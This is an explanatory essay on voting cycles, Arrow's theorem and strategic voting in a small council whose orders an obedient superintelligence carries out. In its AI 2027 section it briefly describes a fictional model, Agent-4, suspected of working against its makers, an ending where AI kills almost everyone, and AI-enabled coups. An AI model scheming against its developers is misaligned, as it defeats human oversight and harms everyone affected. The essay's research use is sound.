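# Preference cycles and strategic voting in councils that command a superintelligence

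## A council that gives orders to an obedient superintelligence

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' differing wishes into one decision. Economists, mathematicians and political scientists developed it with elections, committees and legislatures in mind. Its best-known results are impossibility proofs, which show that no voting rule can satisfy certain short lists of reasonable-sounding requirements. These results hold for any group that must choose a single course of action. One such group, often discussed in writing about advanced AI, is a small council of perhaps three to twenty people whose joint orders a superintelligent AI obeys.

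A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best humans in every field. "Obedient" means that it carries out orders as the people who gave them intended, has no competing goals, and does not favour one council member over another. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee such obedience. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed twelve current or former researchers at leading AI companies about the chance that humans lose control of a superintelligence once it exists. Typical estimates ran from 10 to 80 per cent. Assuming obedience is still useful because it isolates the council's voting problems, which would remain even if engineers solved the technical problem of control.

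Obedience is enough to determine what an AI does if it has one commander, or several who agree. If one council member wants the AI to work on medicine and another wants it to work on weapons, the instruction "obey the council" doesn't determine what the AI should do until someone specifies how to combine the members' wishes. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *AI 2027*, writing that an aligned AI "will follow human orders—but which humans? Any orders?"

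A superintelligence needs a rule for resolving conflicting orders even if the council does not state one. Today's AI agents take instructions from several people at once, but *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that training on a single user gives them no way to arbitrate. They may side with whoever words a demand most assertively. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) built 1,080 test scenarios containing instructions that could not all be followed. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72 to 95 per cent of cases. When they were in separate messages, models followed the first in only 23 to 63 per cent. Word order would presumably affect a superintelligence less. But if the council has not chosen a rule, the superintelligence will act on one it acquired by accident in training.

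### Why so few people might be in command

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, gives two reasons why that dependence might end. Leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal to them alone, and a handful of executives or officials could keep the strongest systems for themselves.

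The Gladstone investigators reach a similar conclusion by considering security. A project that must not leak has to keep its inner group small, so success would leave "a small handful of people" in control. The investigators ask how many of those people should have to sign off on a major decision, but leave the question open. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, goes further and proposes a board of technical experts for a government-run project. Congress would give the board legal authority to approve or block key steps, such as training a new model. The appeal of putting several people in charge rather than one is that they can restrain each other, but they then have to make decisions together.

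### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gives the fullest published picture of such a council. It is a fictional month-by-month scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Neither a superintelligence nor a council of this kind exists, and the scenario is useful mainly because it specifies who sits on the council and what they argue over.

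In the story's October 2027, a leaked memo reveals that Agent-4, the newest model at the fictional American company OpenBrain, may be working against its makers. In response, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. As a compromise, the chief executive proposes giving Agent-4 extra safety training and monitoring it more closely while work continues at almost full speed.

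In AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The scenario has two endings that fork at this decision. AI kills almost everybody in 2030 if OpenBrain keeps racing, while humans stay in control in the ending that follows the 6–4 vote. If one member had changed sides, the vote would have tied, and if two had, the result would have been reversed.

A month later the President folds the trailing American AI companies into the project, and their leaders get a place in it in return for not resisting. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, the President among them. It adopts some rules, which *AI 2027* sets out partly in a note:

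- Any change to the Spec, the written document that describes how the AI should behave, needs sign-off from the full committee.
- Orders that the committee has formally approved outrank orders from individual project leaders, and those outrank orders from anyone else in the project.
- The AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- Every member can read the logs of all interactions with the models, as can the members' staff and AI assistants. The purpose is to stop any member from getting superintelligent help in plotting against the others.

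These rules are sensible, but they don't cover how the committee turns disagreement into a formally approved order. The 6–4 vote looks like a simple majority decision between two options. The sign-off requirement for the Spec seems to give each member a veto, if "full committee" means every member. There is no stated rule for an ordinary choice among three or more options.

In February 2028 the AI lays out three strategies towards China (do nothing, race hard, or make a deal), and the President picks one after consulting the committee. In March its members, who back different presidential candidates, argue over who may use the AI as a campaign adviser. They settle on equal access for both major parties, some out of idealism and some because a colleague might otherwise go to the press. They also wonder whether the Spec should become a compromise that gives each member's view equal weight,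 but mostly avoid answering.

This picture of politics is quite believable, but it relies on the President's seniority and on members' fear of exposure, which another council might lack. An appendix suggests that ambitious members might purge or overrule the rest and keep power permanently. It also suggests that a split could be healthy, since a divided committee would not use the AIs to serve one side.

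They also don't recommend the arrangement. They call the scenario a forecast and say that its happier ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. Their follow-up, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, does recommend a plan, in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. That would presumably make any one council less important, but each group that jointly commanded a powerful AI would still need its own decision rule.

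### Orders, rankings and rules

An *order* is an instruction that the council can give the AI. The *menu* is the set of orders the council can choose from on one occasion. Somebody has to write the menu, and this matters more here than in most committees. *America's Superintelligence Project* observes that the operators of a nuclear weapon choose roughly where to aim and whether to launch, whereas a user can give an AI almost any instruction. In the October 2027 meeting, the menu had at least three entries: stop using Agent-4, carry on as before, or carry on with the chief executive's extra precautions.

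A *ranking* is one member's list of the possible orders from best to worst. For simplicity, rankings contain no ties. A member can rank *m* possible orders in *m*! ways (*m* × (*m* − 1) × … × 1), which is 6 for three orders and 120 for five.

A *profile* consists of every member's ranking of the orders. With *n* members and *m* orders, there are (*m*!)ⁿ possible profiles. Three members and three orders give 6³ = 216. Ten members and five orders give about 6 × 10²⁰, too many for anyone to write the council's constitution case by case.

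The council needs an *aggregation rule*, a fixed procedure that turns what the members report into either one order for the superintelligence or one ranking for the whole council. The rule must give an answer for every profile. It uses only the preferences that members report, which may differ from what they actually want.

This section uses two well-known voting rules as examples. Under *plurality*, each member names one order, and the order named most often wins. Under the *Borda count*, each member ranks the orders, and an order gets one point from that member for each order ranked below it. The order with the highest total wins. With *m* orders to choose from, a member's favourite therefore gets *m* − 1 points from that member, the next gets *m* − 2, and the last gets none.

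These rules can give different results. Suppose a council of five is choosing whether the AI should build a port, a railway or a dam. Three members rank them port, railway, dam. The other two rank them railway, dam, port.

| Order | Members naming it first | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| Port | 3 | (3 × 2) + (2 × 0) = 6 |
| Railway | 2 | (3 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 7 |
| Dam | 0 | (3 × 0) + (2 × 1) = 2 |

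Plurality picks the port, which a majority of the members like best, while the Borda count picks the railway, which nobody ranks last. Both choices are defensible. A perfectly obedient AI would build the port under plurality and the railway under the Borda count, even though the five members and their wishes are the same. So whoever chooses the voting rule has already decided part of what the AI will do.

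### How the council differs from a parliament

Most writing on voting is about larger bodies. This council differs from a parliament in its size, what happens after a vote, and the help its members can get.

In a small council, one vote often decides the outcome. When a council with an odd number of members, *n*, chooses between two orders, a member's vote is decisive exactly when the other *n* − 1 split evenly. If each of the others voted independently and was equally likely to choose either order, the chance of an even split would be the number of ways to pick half of them, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. This is 50 per cent in a council of three, 37.5 per cent in a council of five, about 19 per cent in a council of nineteen and about 3 per cent in a chamber of 651.

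The gap widens when opinion leans to one side. If each of the other members favours the same order with probability 0.7, the chance that one member's vote is decisive is still 42 per cent in the council of three, but about 4 per cent in the council of nineteen and less than one in a trillion in the large chamber. These figures are rough, because real members form factions and follow leaders instead of voting independently. Still, a member of a small council has good reason to think hard about how to vote.

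The AI also carries out the council's orders fully and fast. A parliament's decisions pass through ministries, courts and local officials, who delay them, reinterpret them and occasionally refuse. Forethought's argument about soldiers and civil servants applies here too, because an AI that does the work removes this friction. In *AI 2027*, almost a million AI researchers are working at 40 times human speed by April 2028. If the committee met weekly, each of them would do about nine months of work at a human pace between meetings. A parliament can often repeal a bad law before it has had much effect, but this council might find that the AI had already finished carrying out a bad order.

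Finally, the members may have superhuman advisers. The OpenBrain chief executive runs most of his decisions past the AI, and the President consults it on geopolitics. Its 400,000 copies prepare full research reports on the hundred questions they predict a leader will ask next. This advice could help a council find compromises that its members would have missed. It could also help a single member work out how to vote strategically. The committee's open logs would make it hard to get such help secretly, but the help would be just as effective.

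### Ada, Ben and Chen

Three members and three orders are enough to show most of the difficulties, so the same small example is used throughout. Ada, Ben and Chen are the council's members and have equal votes. They choose among three orders, Medicine, Energy and Defence, each named for the field in which the AI would work. Each order would take up the AI's main effort for a year, so the council can give only one.

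| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Medicine | Energy | Defence |
| Ben | Energy | Defence | Medicine |
| Chen | Defence | Medicine | Energy |

Ada most wants the AI to spend the year on Medicine, then Energy, then Defence. The other rows read the same way. These are the members' true preferences, and the AI will carry out whichever order the council gives. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majorities among the three form a cycle.

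## Preference cycles: when every order loses to another

Suppose Ada, Ben and Chen compare their three orders two at a time, and each votes for whichever of the two they rank higher.

| Vote | Ada | Ben | Chen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine or Energy | Medicine | Energy | Medicine | Medicine wins 2–1 |
| Energy or Defence | Energy | Energy | Defence | Energy wins 2–1 |
| Defence or Medicine | Medicine | Defence | Defence | Defence wins 2–1 |

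Whatever the AI is working on, two of the three members agree on something else they would rather it did. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. It doesn't depend on having only three voters or on narrow margins. *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences* (Gehrlein and Lepelley, 2010) reproduces Condorcet's own example with 60 voters, in which A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25.

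*An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) gives the standard definitions. A majority prefers X to Y if more members rank X above Y than rank Y above X. A *majority winner*, or Condorcet winner, is an order that a majority prefers to each of the others on the menu. A *preference cycle* is a list of orders in which a majority prefers each order to the next and the last to the first.

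If the number of members is odd and nobody ranks two orders equally, a menu with no majority winner must contain a cycle. With three orders, a cycle also rules out a majority winner, but with four or more it may not. Suppose all three members put a fourth order, Housing, at the top of their lists. Medicine, Energy and Defence still form a cycle, but Housing beats each of them and is the majority winner.

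A cycle is easily confused with a tie, a deadlock or a change of mind. In a tie, equal numbers support each side, as when a committee of ten splits 5–5. A casting vote settles a tie, but it wouldn't help Ada, Ben and Chen, because each of their votes already has a clear winner. In a deadlock, no proposal can get the support the rules require, whereas in their council some proposal can always pass. Nor has anyone changed their mind. An outsider who saw the council order Medicine in January, Defence in February and Energy in March might think its members were fickle, even though all three had wanted the same things throughout.

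### An AI that obeys the latest majority

The most obvious rule for an obedient AI is to switch whenever a majority prefers some other order to the current one. Say it starts on Medicine. Chen proposes Defence and Ben agrees, so the AI drops Medicine. Defence is Ada's last choice, so she proposes Energy, which is Ben's favourite, and the two of them outvote Chen. Energy is Chen's last choice, so Chen proposes Medicine and Ada agrees. After three votes the AI is back on Medicine, which is Ben's last choice, so Ben has reason to propose Defence and the cycle can repeat.

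Each of these votes gives two members a project they rank one place higher and gives the third a project they rank two places lower. After a full cycle of three votes, these moves cancel out for every member, so no one has gained anything and the council has abandoned three projects. This happens even though the AI has not disobeyed or misunderstood anyone. If the AI worked as fast as the AI researchers in *AI 2027*, a council that voted weekly would abandon, at every meeting, work that would take humans many months.

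The council could stop the switching by refusing to reopen a decision for a year. It would then keep whichever order won the last vote before the ban, which gives power to whoever arranges the votes.

### How likely a cycle is

With three members and three orders, there are 216 possible profiles. A cycle occurs only when the members hold three different rankings that are rotations of one another, as Ada, Ben and Chen do. There are two such sets, one made up of the rotations of Medicine–Energy–Defence and the other of the rotations of Defence–Energy–Medicine. The members can share out each set in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles have no majority winner. If every profile is equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or about 5.6 per cent.

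The figures below give the chance of no majority winner for larger councils and menus under the same assumption. They come from probabilities that Harrison-Trainor collects.

| Members | 3 orders | 5 orders | 8 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 16.0% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 20.0% | 33.4% |
| 7 | 7.5% | 21.5% | 35.9% |
| Very many | 8.8% | 25.1% | 41.5% |

The number of orders to choose from affects the chance of a cycle much more than the size of the council does. Going from three members to seven raises that chance by about two percentage points when there are three orders, while going from three orders to eight raises it by more than twenty.

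Most of this literature concerns elections with many voters and few candidates. A council commanding a superintelligence could easily have few members and many options, because it can ask for almost anything. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives* (Sauermann, 2022) studies that case. With three voters and *m* options, the chance that a majority winner exists is about 2.78/√*m* when *m* is large, which gives about 28 per cent for a hundred options and 9 per cent for a thousand. With more voters, the chance falls faster as the number of options grows.

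All these numbers depend on the assumption that each member is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the others. Social choice theorists call this assumption the *impartial culture*, and nobody defends it as a description of real people. Gehrlein and Lepelley explain that it tends to produce too many cycles because no option has any expected advantage over another. Most majorities are therefore narrow, and a few chance votes can turn a consistent set of majorities into a cycle. The two authors value the assumption mainly for showing that a paradox is rare even in conditions that favour it.

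In *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) prove a result for a very large group of voters drawn from a population and choosing among three options. Any departure from the impartial culture lowers the chance of a cycle, unless the population's preferences already contain one. If they don't, and at least one pair of options is not evenly balanced, the chance goes to zero as the group grows.

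This theorem applies only to very large groups. In a small council, some departures make cycles much more likely. Sauermann calculates the worst case, in which each member holds one of a set of rotated rankings, all equally likely. With three orders, the chance of no majority winner is then 2/9, or 22 per cent, for three members and 48 per cent for seven.

Whether 5.6 per cent overestimates a particular council's chance of a cycle depends on how its members' wishes are related. Shared values lower the figure quickly. Suppose each member has a 50 per cent chance of holding one particular ranking, perhaps because it follows from values common to them all, and otherwise picks a ranking at random. The chance of a cycle among three members and three orders then halves to 2.8 per cent. If the chance of holding the shared ranking is 80 per cent, it drops to 0.6 per cent. Sauermann makes the same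 point about friends choosing a holiday rental, who usually manage to settle on one because some rentals are better than others.

Members can also disagree strongly without producing a cycle if their views differ along a single scale. Suppose they all place the orders on a scale from most cautious to fastest, and each likes an order less the further it lies from their own ideal. A council with an odd number of members then always has a majority winner. Much of the argument in *AI 2027* about whether to slow down looks like this.

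An AI that gave every member the same accurate forecast of each order's effects would presumably bring their rankings closer together where they disagreed about facts, but much less so where they disagreed about who should get what.

### Dividing a fixed resource

Suppose the council's three members must decide how many of its 60 data centres each may use, and each member wants only to get as many as possible. No division can be a majority winner. Under any division, at least one member holds some data centres, and the other two can both gain by voting 2–1 to take them and share them out.

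An order to divide things equally also loses to another order. In the sequence below, two members gain at every step, and the fourth vote brings the council back to where it started.

| Division | Ada | Ben | Chen | Who votes for it against the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 | |
| After vote 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 | Ada and Ben |
| After vote 2 | 0 | 36 | 24 | Ben and Chen |
| After vote 3 | 6 | 12 | 42 | Ada and Chen |
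| After vote 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Ada and Ben |

Under these assumptions, the chance of having no majority winner is 100 per cent rather than 5.6 per cent. A larger council doesn't help, because in a council of twenty, nineteen members can gain by taking the twentieth's share. Adding data centres doesn't help either, as long as the members are still deciding how to split them.

The argument relies on the members being selfish. If two of the three thought equal shares were best, even when they could gain more from another division, equal shares would win every vote. It is hard to guess how much of a council's business resembles this example. Choosing a research priority seems mostly different, but dividing computing power, territory or control over the AI itself seems very similar.

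### Cycles in real votes

William Riker, the American political scientist who did most to bring the paradox to his discipline's attention, thought that cycles were almost universal, according to Kurrild-Klitgaard's *Empirical social choice* (2014). He believed we seldom see them because we lack reliable information about how people rank all the options. Riker searched legislative records for examples. Harrison-Trainor lists his claim that amendments to a 1953 agricultural appropriation act formed a cycle in the US House of Representatives, along with cycles that other researchers reported in the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments.

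A legislature rarely votes on every pair of options, so somebody has to infer the missing comparison. Gerry Mackie's long book *Democracy Defended* is about this problem, and includes chapters titled "More of Riker's cycles debunked" and "Other cycles debunked". His first major case is a 1956 bill to fund school construction. The House amended it to forbid segregation in areas receiving the money, and the amended bill then failed. A cycle would require a majority for the amendment, a majority for no bill over the amended bill, and a majority for the original bill over no bill. The votes bear on the first two, but the third is a judgement about what would have happened. In *Assuming irrational actors* (2009), Mackie challenges Riker's account of that third majority, noting that Riker told the story in two versions and that later researchers offered another. In *Unmanipulating the manipulation*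 (2009), Mackie replies to Riker on the Wilmot Proviso, an 1846 amendment to ban slavery in land that the United States hoped to acquire from Mexico.

Riker's position still has defenders. Levmore's review praises many of Mackie's points, though its title, *Public Choice Defended*, defends the field Mackie attacked. The more substantial reply to Mackie is that we may lack the information needed to detect cycles. Kurrild-Klitgaard discusses Romania's 2009 presidential election, in which Traian Băsescu beat Mircea Geoană in the run-off by 50.33 per cent to 49.66. Campaign polls suggested that a majority preferred a third candidate, Crin Antonescu, to Băsescu, and that a majority preferred Geoană to Antonescu, which together with the run-off result would make a cycle. Without those polls nobody would have suspected one. Kurrild-Klitgaard asks whether such cases are rare or just rarely observable.

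Survey evidence suggests that preference cycles are rare in national elections. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries, in which more than 420,000 people rated parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair. The raw data contained one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. To check whether they had missed any cycles by chance, they also drew 10,000 new samples from each election's data. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of those samples contained a cycle.

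This is strong evidence against Riker's view as it applies to mass elections, but weaker evidence about a council of three to twenty members. The theorem of Tsetlin and colleagues would lead us to expect few cycles in a large electorate even if small groups had many. Voters also tend to judge parties along a few familiar lines of conflict, and they are not dividing resources such as data centres among themselves, as council members might. Laboratory experiments provide better evidence about small committees with something to divide.

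### Committees that vote again and again

Battaglini and Palfrey (2006), in *The Dynamics of Distributive Politics*, had committees of three Princeton students repeatedly divide 60 units of money. In each round, every member proposed a division, and a computer picked one of the three at random. The committee then voted between that proposal and the division already in force. The winning division determined everyone's earnings for that round and became the one in force for the next. A die roll determined whether the game continued, usually with a 75 per cent chance, and the experimenters reshuffled the committees after each game.

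In two sessions, with 21 students in all, the menu had four entries. One version offered an equal split of 20–20–20 and three divisions that gave one member 30 and the others 15 each. The equal split is the majority winner in this version, since two members always prefer 20 to 15. The other version offered the equal split and three divisions that gave two members 30 each and the third nothing. In this version the equal split loses to every alternative. The three unequal divisions tie with each other, because the member who gets 30 either way is indifferent and the other two disagree, so this menu has no majority winner but is not strictly a cycle.

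Committees chose the equal split in 136 of 215 rounds (63 per cent) when it was a majority winner, but in only 24 of 291 rounds (8 per cent) when it was not. In 96 per cent of votes across the two versions, the students backed whatever paid them more in that round, rather than voting out of fairness. When they had to choose between 30 as one of a pair and 20 in an equal split, they took the 30 in 56 of 65 cases.

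Yet the committees without a majority winner did not switch constantly. Once two members had a 30–30–0 division, it survived into the next round 78 per cent of the time. The excluded member could not offer either partner more than they already had, and the partners mostly proposed keeping the same coalition. The AI in the earlier example keeps switching because its rule acts on every available majority at once. A committee that considers one proposal at a time, chosen at random from its members' suggestions, changes course more slowly, and the excluded member may stay excluded for a while.

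Three further sessions, with 12 students each, allowed any division in whole numbers. This is the data-centre problem, which has no majority winner. In the two sessions with a 75 per cent chance of continuing, only 10 per cent of outcomes were equal or nearly equal, while 64 per cent favoured a pair and 26 per cent gave most of the money to one person. In the third session, where the chance was 83 per cent, 43 per cent of outcomes were equal or nearly equal. Committees in that session that reached such a division kept it 88 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent in the other two sessions.

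Battaglini and Palfrey explain this by supposing that people dislike swings in income. A steady 20 is then worth more than 60 in one round and nothing in the next two, so a member who expects many more rounds has a reason not to take the 60. This is encouraging for a council whose members expect to serve together for years. But the patient condition was tested in only one session, with twelve students playing for about $30 each. The restraint also depends on members believing that there will be another vote.

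### Are cycles a good thing?

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983) that critics have misjudged cycles. Pluralists, who study how competing groups share power, think a democracy is stable when opponents on one question are allies on another. Social choice theorists associate essentially the same patterns of preference with unstable decisions. Miller suggests that this instability in decisions helps keep the democracy stable, because people who lose today can hope to win tomorrow and so have a reason to keep following the rules.

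The core of this can be proved. In *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (1992), Miller defines a permanent winner as someone on the winning side of every two-way vote, and a permanent loser as someone on the losing side of every one. The majority's preferences match the ranking of a permanent winner, if there is one, and reverse the ranking of a permanent loser, if there is one. One person's ranking contains no cycle, and neither does its reverse, so the majority's preferences contain no cycle in either case. If there is a cycle, then, the council has no permanent winners or losers. For example, Ada, Ben and Chen each win two of their three votes.

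If Ada and Ben instead held the same ranking and Chen held the reverse, medicine would be a majority winner, every decision would be stable, and Chen would lose every vote. The Law & Liberty essay *Does "Social Choice" Theory Support Heightened Judicial Review?* gives a real example of the harm a stable majority can do. The Alabama legislature of the 1930s easily formed stable majorities for racially oppressive laws.

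The same essay also raises a problem for Miller, which is that shifting majorities can overturn good decisions as easily as bad ones. A cycle is enough to rule out permanent losers, but it's a wasteful way to do so if the council has to keep changing projects. It also isn't necessary, since Miller shows that with four or more options, majority preferences can be consistent while everybody wins some votes and loses others.

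Miller's defence faces a more serious difficulty when orders cannot be undone, because it relies mainly on the losers getting another chance. That is reasonable for a year's research priorities, but it fails if the order is to launch a weapon, change the AI's goals or remove a member from the council. Suppose Defence meant building something that nobody could later dismantle. Ben and Chen could still vote to replace Medicine with Defence. Ada and Ben would still prefer Energy to Defence, but once it was built they could not undo it.

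Cycles may even tempt members to give irreversible orders. In the data centre example, suppose Ada and Ben currently have 30 each. If coalitions keep changing at random, each member will be in the winning pair about two-thirds of the time and can expect to average 20. If Ada and Ben ordered the AI to freeze the present division and ignore all later votes on it, they would keep 30 each for good. Both should want this, and they have the votes to pass it. A parliament that tried this would depend on later officials and courts to respect the freeze, but an obedient superintelligence might enforce it itself. So Miller's argument seems right about decisions the council can revisit, provided that an ordinary majority cannot make them permanent.

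A higher voting threshold can provide that protection, and a high enough one also makes cycles impossible. Suppose a new order replaces the current one only if at least *q* of the *n* members prefer it. In a cycle of *m* orders, each step has at most *n* − *q* opponents, so the cycle draws at most *m*(*n* − *q*) objections. If that number is smaller than *n*, at least one member objects to no step. That member would have to prefer each order to the one before it all the way round the cycle, which no consistent ranking allows. Cycles therefore cannot occur when *q* is greater than *n*(*m* − 1)/*m*. For three orders this means more than two-thirds of the council, such as 7 members out of 10 or 14 out of 20. For eight orders it means 9 out of 10 or 18 out of 20, and unanimity in any council of eight or fewer. When the council is dividing a resource finely, only unanimity rules out cycles. But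 a high threshold also makes the current order hard to remove, however bad it is. McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that simple majority rule protects the worst-off minority more than any other rule because it makes a bad outcome easiest to overturn. That argument has less force for orders that nobody can overturn afterwards, where a high threshold looks more attractive. But carrying on as before can be irreversible too. The committee in *AI 2027* voted 6–4 to slow down, and a rule requiring seven votes out of ten to change course would have kept it racing.

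## Arrow's theorem and the idea of the council's will

Majority votes between pairs of orders can form a cycle, but many other rules never do. The Borda count, for example, gives each order a number of points, so it always produces a ranking. A council could choose such a rule and define "the will of the council" as the ranking it produces. But in 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such rule breaks at least one of a short list of modest-looking requirements.

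When a council chooses among three or more possible orders, no rule that turns every possible combination of members' rankings into a consistent ranking for the council can satisfy unanimity, independence of irrelevant alternatives and non-dictatorship together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states these conditions in the form most writers now use.

"Consistent" means that if the council ranks Medicine above Energy and Energy above Defence, it also ranks Medicine above Defence. Ties are allowed. Majority voting between pairs of options is not consistent here, because the three members' actual preferences produce a cycle.

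*Unanimity* means that if every member ranks one order above another, so does the council. If all three members preferred Energy to Defence, a rule that put Defence higher would break this condition.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means that the council's ranking of two orders depends only on how the members rank those two. The Borda count violates this condition. In the earlier council of five, three members ranked port, railway, dam and two ranked railway, dam, port, and the railway won by 7 points to the port's 6. Suppose those two members move the dam to last place, so that they rank railway, port, dam. The port then beats the railway by 8 points to 7 and the AI builds the port, even though no member has changed their mind about whether a port is better than a railway.

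*Non-dictatorship* means that no single member's preferences between orders always become the council's, whatever the others want. This is a weak requirement. Mishra (2023) points out in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that a rule giving all the power to two people would satisfy it.

### Why someone must be a dictator

The usual proof has two steps, and *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) gives a short version. A group of members is *decisive* for one order over another if the council ranks the first above the second whenever everyone in the group does, however the other members rank them. Unanimity makes the whole council decisive for every pair of orders.

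The first step is to show that a group that can decide one pair of options can decide every pair. Suppose the council ranks Medicine above Energy whenever everyone in a certain group does, even when every other member disagrees. Now suppose everyone in the group ranks Medicine first, Energy second and Defence third, while everyone outside it ranks Energy first and the other two in any order.

1. The council ranks Medicine above Energy, because the group gets its way on that pair.
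2. The council ranks Energy above Defence, because every member does.
3. By consistency, the council ranks Medicine above Defence.
4. The outsiders could hold any view about Medicine and Defence, and by independence nobody's view of Energy can affect that pair. So the group is decisive for Medicine over Defence.

A similar argument shows that the group is decisive for Defence over Energy if the group ranks Defence first, Medicine second and Energy third, and everyone else puts Medicine last. Repeating these two arguments shows that the group is decisive for every pair in both directions, and any further order on the menu can take Defence's place.

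The second step is to show that decisive groups shrink. Split any decisive group of two or more members into two parts. Let everyone in one part have Ada's ranking, everyone in the other part have Ben's, and everyone outside the group have Chen's. Ada's and Ben's rankings both put Energy above Defence, so the council does too. It then has two possibilities:

- If the council ranks Medicine above Defence, it agrees with Ada's part against everyone else. By independence it will do so whenever the members split that way on that pair, so by the first step Ada's part is decisive on every pair.
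- If it does not, Defence is at least level with Medicine. Energy is above Defence, so Energy is also above Medicine. Only Ben's part wants that, so Ben's part is decisive on every pair.

Either way, a smaller group is decisive. If we start with the whole council of twenty and keep splitting the decisive group, we reach a single decisive member, a dictator, after at most nineteen splits.

The profile in the second step is the preference cycle from the previous section. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove that a rule that satisfies Arrow's other conditions, but is not required to be consistent, must sometimes produce a cycle through every order on the menu.

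The theorem guarantees a failure in at least one profile but does not establish how often failures occur. Majority voting meets every condition except consistency, which fails in only 12 of the 216 possible profiles when three members choose among three orders.

### Does the AI need a full ranking?

The AI carries out one order at a time, so it may not need to know how the council ranks the other options. *Lecture 2* (Demuynck, 2026) makes this point about group decisions in general. The economist James Buchanan raised a deeper objection in 1954, that Arrow took a property of individual choice and expected groups to have it too.

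A ranking is useful mainly when the available options change. Suppose the council's rule picks Medicine from the three orders, and engineers then find that Energy is impossible. Medicine is still available and no new option has appeared, so it seems the council should stick with it. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) calls this requirement contraction consistency. But Ben and Chen both prefer Defence to Medicine, so sticking with Medicine lets one member overrule two. The same thing happens if the rule picks Energy and Defence drops out, or if it picks Defence and Medicine drops out.

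Arrow's theorem does not strictly apply to a rule that names only a winner, but under such a rule the council's choice between two orders must depend on which other orders were available. That tradeoff may be worth making, but it gives members a reason to fight over which orders are considered.

Another option is to keep the ranking but require only the council's strict preferences to be consistent, not its ties. The council could then rank Medicine level with Energy and Energy level with Defence, yet put Defence above Medicine. The Indian economist Amartya Sen showed that some rules satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions if we allow this. The philosopher Allan Gibbard then showed that every such rule has an *oligarchy*, a group whose members can impose any preference they all share and can each veto any preference they oppose.

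If Ben and Chen were the oligarchs, they would agree only that Defence is better than Medicine, and the other two pairs would tie. If all three members were oligarchs, they would agree on nothing and the AI would have no instruction. Larger oligarchies agree even less. If twenty members ranked two orders independently and at random, the chance that they all agreed would be about 1 in 524,000.

Weakening the consistency requirement therefore replaces a dictator with a set of vetoes. A council might want vetoes for irreversible orders, and the committee in *AI 2027* seems to have them for changes to the Spec. They are of little use for choosing what the AI should do this year.

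### Why a third order might matter

Critics of the theorem most often attack independence. Arrow defended it with the example of a candidate who dies after the vote, arguing that people's opinions of the dead candidate shouldn't affect the choice among the survivors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the set of candidates shrinks here while everyone's preferences stay the same, whereas independence concerns changes in preferences.

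Arrow also argued that we can only observe preferences among available options. But a third option is often available. In the 2000 American presidential election, Ralph Nader was on the ballot with George W. Bush and Al Gore, and voters' opinions of him were as observable as their opinions of the other two. Independence still forbids using those opinions to rank Bush against Gore. Mackie, Riker's critic from the previous section, thinks Arrow's defenders switch between two meanings of "irrelevant". Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames the mid-century philosophy of logical positivism for leading Arrow to impose the condition.

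Fairness gives another reason to look at third orders. Suppose Ada holds most of the council's chips and Ben holds most of its electricity. One natural test of whether this is fair is to ask if either would rather have the other's share. This depends on what they think of the division with the shares swapped, which is a third order. The economist Marc Fleurbaey uses a similar example to argue for a weaker form of independence.

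The best argument for independence is that rules without it are easy to manipulate. In the port example, the three members who wanted the port could have got it under the Borda count by pretending to like the railway least. A rule that satisfied independence would prevent this tactic, but it would have to violate another of Arrow's conditions.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that a group using rankings has to weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. Many rules then become available, but they give different results. The paper's example of this has 23 voters, slightly more than our largest council.

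| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Each option is "the will of the group" under a different respectable voting rule. The Borda count picks C. Instant run-off, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, picks A. Ranked pairs, which here discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, picks B.

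### Are all profiles possible?

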